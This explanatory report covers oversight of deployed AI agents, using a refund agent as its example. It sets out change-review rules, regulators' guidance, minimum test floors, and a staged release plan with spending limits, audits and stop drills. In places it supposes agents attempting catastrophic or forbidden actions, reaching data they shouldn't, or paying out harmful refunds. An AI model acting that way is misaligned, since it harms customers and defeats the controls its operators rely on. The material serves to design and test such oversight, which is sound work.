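When an agent fails, someone has to tell affected customers, record what happened and decide whether the agent may continue. Researchers at Princeton recommend a system like the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects anonymous, structured reports so that airlines can learn from one another's mistakes. The researchers would label each agent failure by type, such as inconsistency or poor self-assessment. This could warn other businesses about a weakness in a model they all use, but a company may gain little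 by publicising its failures.

A correction is itself a change, and so is an update from the vendor. IMDA advises companies to define in advance which changes start a review, because changing one agent can affect others that depend on it. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that cancel earlier evidence, changes that call for some retesting and changes that have no effect on it. For the refund agent, the rules might be:

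| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New model | Hold payments for employees to release until the agent has passed a new test |
| New tool or wider permission | Test the new action separately, and repeat the tests of forbidden actions |
| New instruction about refunds | Repeat the stored tests and check a new random sample |
| Corrected spelling in a greeting | Repeat the stored tests automatically |

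Even a change in wording should get a quick automatic test, because a language model can respond to it in unexpected ways. Stored tests can catch the return of an old fault, and a random sample can reveal new ones. Both worked examples in Hsu and colleagues' proposal expire after a month even if nothing has changed. Princeton's researchers also want regular retesting but don't set a fixed interval.

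### What official guidance asks

Singapore has the most detailed of the official guidance compared in the table. Its digital ministry launched the IMDA framework on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised the framework in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

| Body | What it asks of agents or their operators | Status |
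|---|---|---|
| IMDA, Singapore | Least privilege, approval of high-stakes actions, tests, gradual rollout, monitoring | Guidance for all organisations, version 1.5, May 2026 |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Software that checks identity, authority and risk limits before each action | Reference model for finance, July 2026 |
| US banking regulators | Nothing specific to agents; their model-risk guidance excludes them | Guidance SR 26-2, April 2026 |
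| NIST, the US standards institute | Security evaluations, agent identity and interoperability are its priorities | Standards work under way |
| European Union | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems, in proportion to risk and autonomy | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |

IMDA's case study of Dayos, an automation company, shows how the Singaporean advice might work. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether human review was practical. Its agent handles 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The case study doesn't report how many errors the audits found.

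The European duty comes from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Hsu and colleagues note that the Act requires oversight without defining levels of autonomy. A company subject to the oversight requirement will still have to decide which actions a person must approve.

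In March, Princeton researchers wrote to the US agency NIST proposing that agents meet reliability thresholds before moving from testing to production. The thresholds would depend on the work and would be higher for financial transactions than for an internal research assistant. Hsu and colleagues say NIST's general AI risk framework has no metric or threshold.

#### Minimum scores for financial agents

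In a working draft from the industry consortium MLCommons, Hsu and colleagues propose that each agent at a bank or insurer have a document called a profile. It states the agent's tier of autonomy, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The draft ranks actions roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to creating further agents. The institution can base the profile on its own documents, its own tests, or tests by an independent assessor, and the profile states which it used.

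An agent must also meet a set of minimum results, called floors. A coding agent, for example, must attempt no catastrophic action during the test and must recognise the limits of its assigned work "above the mandatory threshold". The draft doesn't set that threshold or a general number of test runs, so a bank would have to supply both. Without a set number of runs, meeting the floor for catastrophic actions means little, since an agent that attempts one in every 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of passing a test of 100. The floors are still useful because a high average score can't make up for failing one.

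### An illustrative release plan for the refund agent

The plan below is an illustration, and its limits and volumes are invented. An employee decides every case at first, and the agent gains permissions as evidence accumulates. The agent never has a tool that returns a customer's address.

| Stage | Entry evidence | Support | Grounds for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposals only: the agent recommends a decision and can't pay | No harmful action on 300 different past requests; every forbidden action fails in testing | An employee decides each case; planted errors measure the reviewers | The agent reaches data it shouldn't, or reviewers miss more than 10% of planted errors |
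| 2. Held payments: the agent prepares refunds and messages, and an employee releases them | At most two harmful proposals in 1,000 | Fixed checks, complete logs, daily comparison with payment records | A payment or message leaves without release |
| 3. Small refunds alone: up to $50 for late or broken items, paid to the original card after a day's delay | No harmful action on 3,000 held requests of these kinds | Limits of $500 an hour and $4,000 a day; an employee on call who can stop the agent; 300 random audits a month | Two harmful refunds in a month's audit, any disclosure of personal data, or a failed stop or repair drill |
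| 4. Limited refunds alone: up to $200, except for gift cards and suspected fraud | No harmful action on 3,000 held requests of the newly added kinds; three months at stage 3 without withdrawal | Limits of $1,500 an hour and $15,000 a day; the same audits and drills | As at stage 3, or escalated cases that wait more than one working day |

The shop should build the logs and alerts before it needs them. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, set up central logging and monitoring in the first phase of its rollout, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. It then made the approvers' work easier before expanding. The one-day delay at stage 3 is a similar precaution, giving the shop time to cancel a wrong refund before the money leaves.

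The audit rule balances the risk of withdrawing an acceptable agent against the risk of keeping a harmful one. If the agent does harm on one request in 1,000, a random sample of 300 has about a 4% chance of containing two or more harmful refunds, so the shop would rarely withdraw an acceptable agent. If the rate rises to ten in 1,000, the chance is about 80%. At five in 1,000 it is only 44%, and the shop might need a second month to notice. Until then, the shop has to rely on spending limits, complaints and payment records to limit or detect the harm.

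Withdrawal normally moves the agent back one stage, and only for the affected kind of refund. A disclosure of personal data stops the agent completely until someone finds the cause. A new model returns to stage 2 and has to pass 3,000 held requests before it may pay refunds on its own.

This support takes up some of the time the agent saves. Suppose that at stage 4 the agent settles 8,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests alone. Employees would spend about 67 hours a month checking its proposals on the other 2,000 and ten hours on audits, compared with 333 hours to check all 10,000. Each new model would add 100 hours of checking. If the vendor changed the model every month, the shop would save a little under half of its checking time. It would also have to pay for the employee on call.
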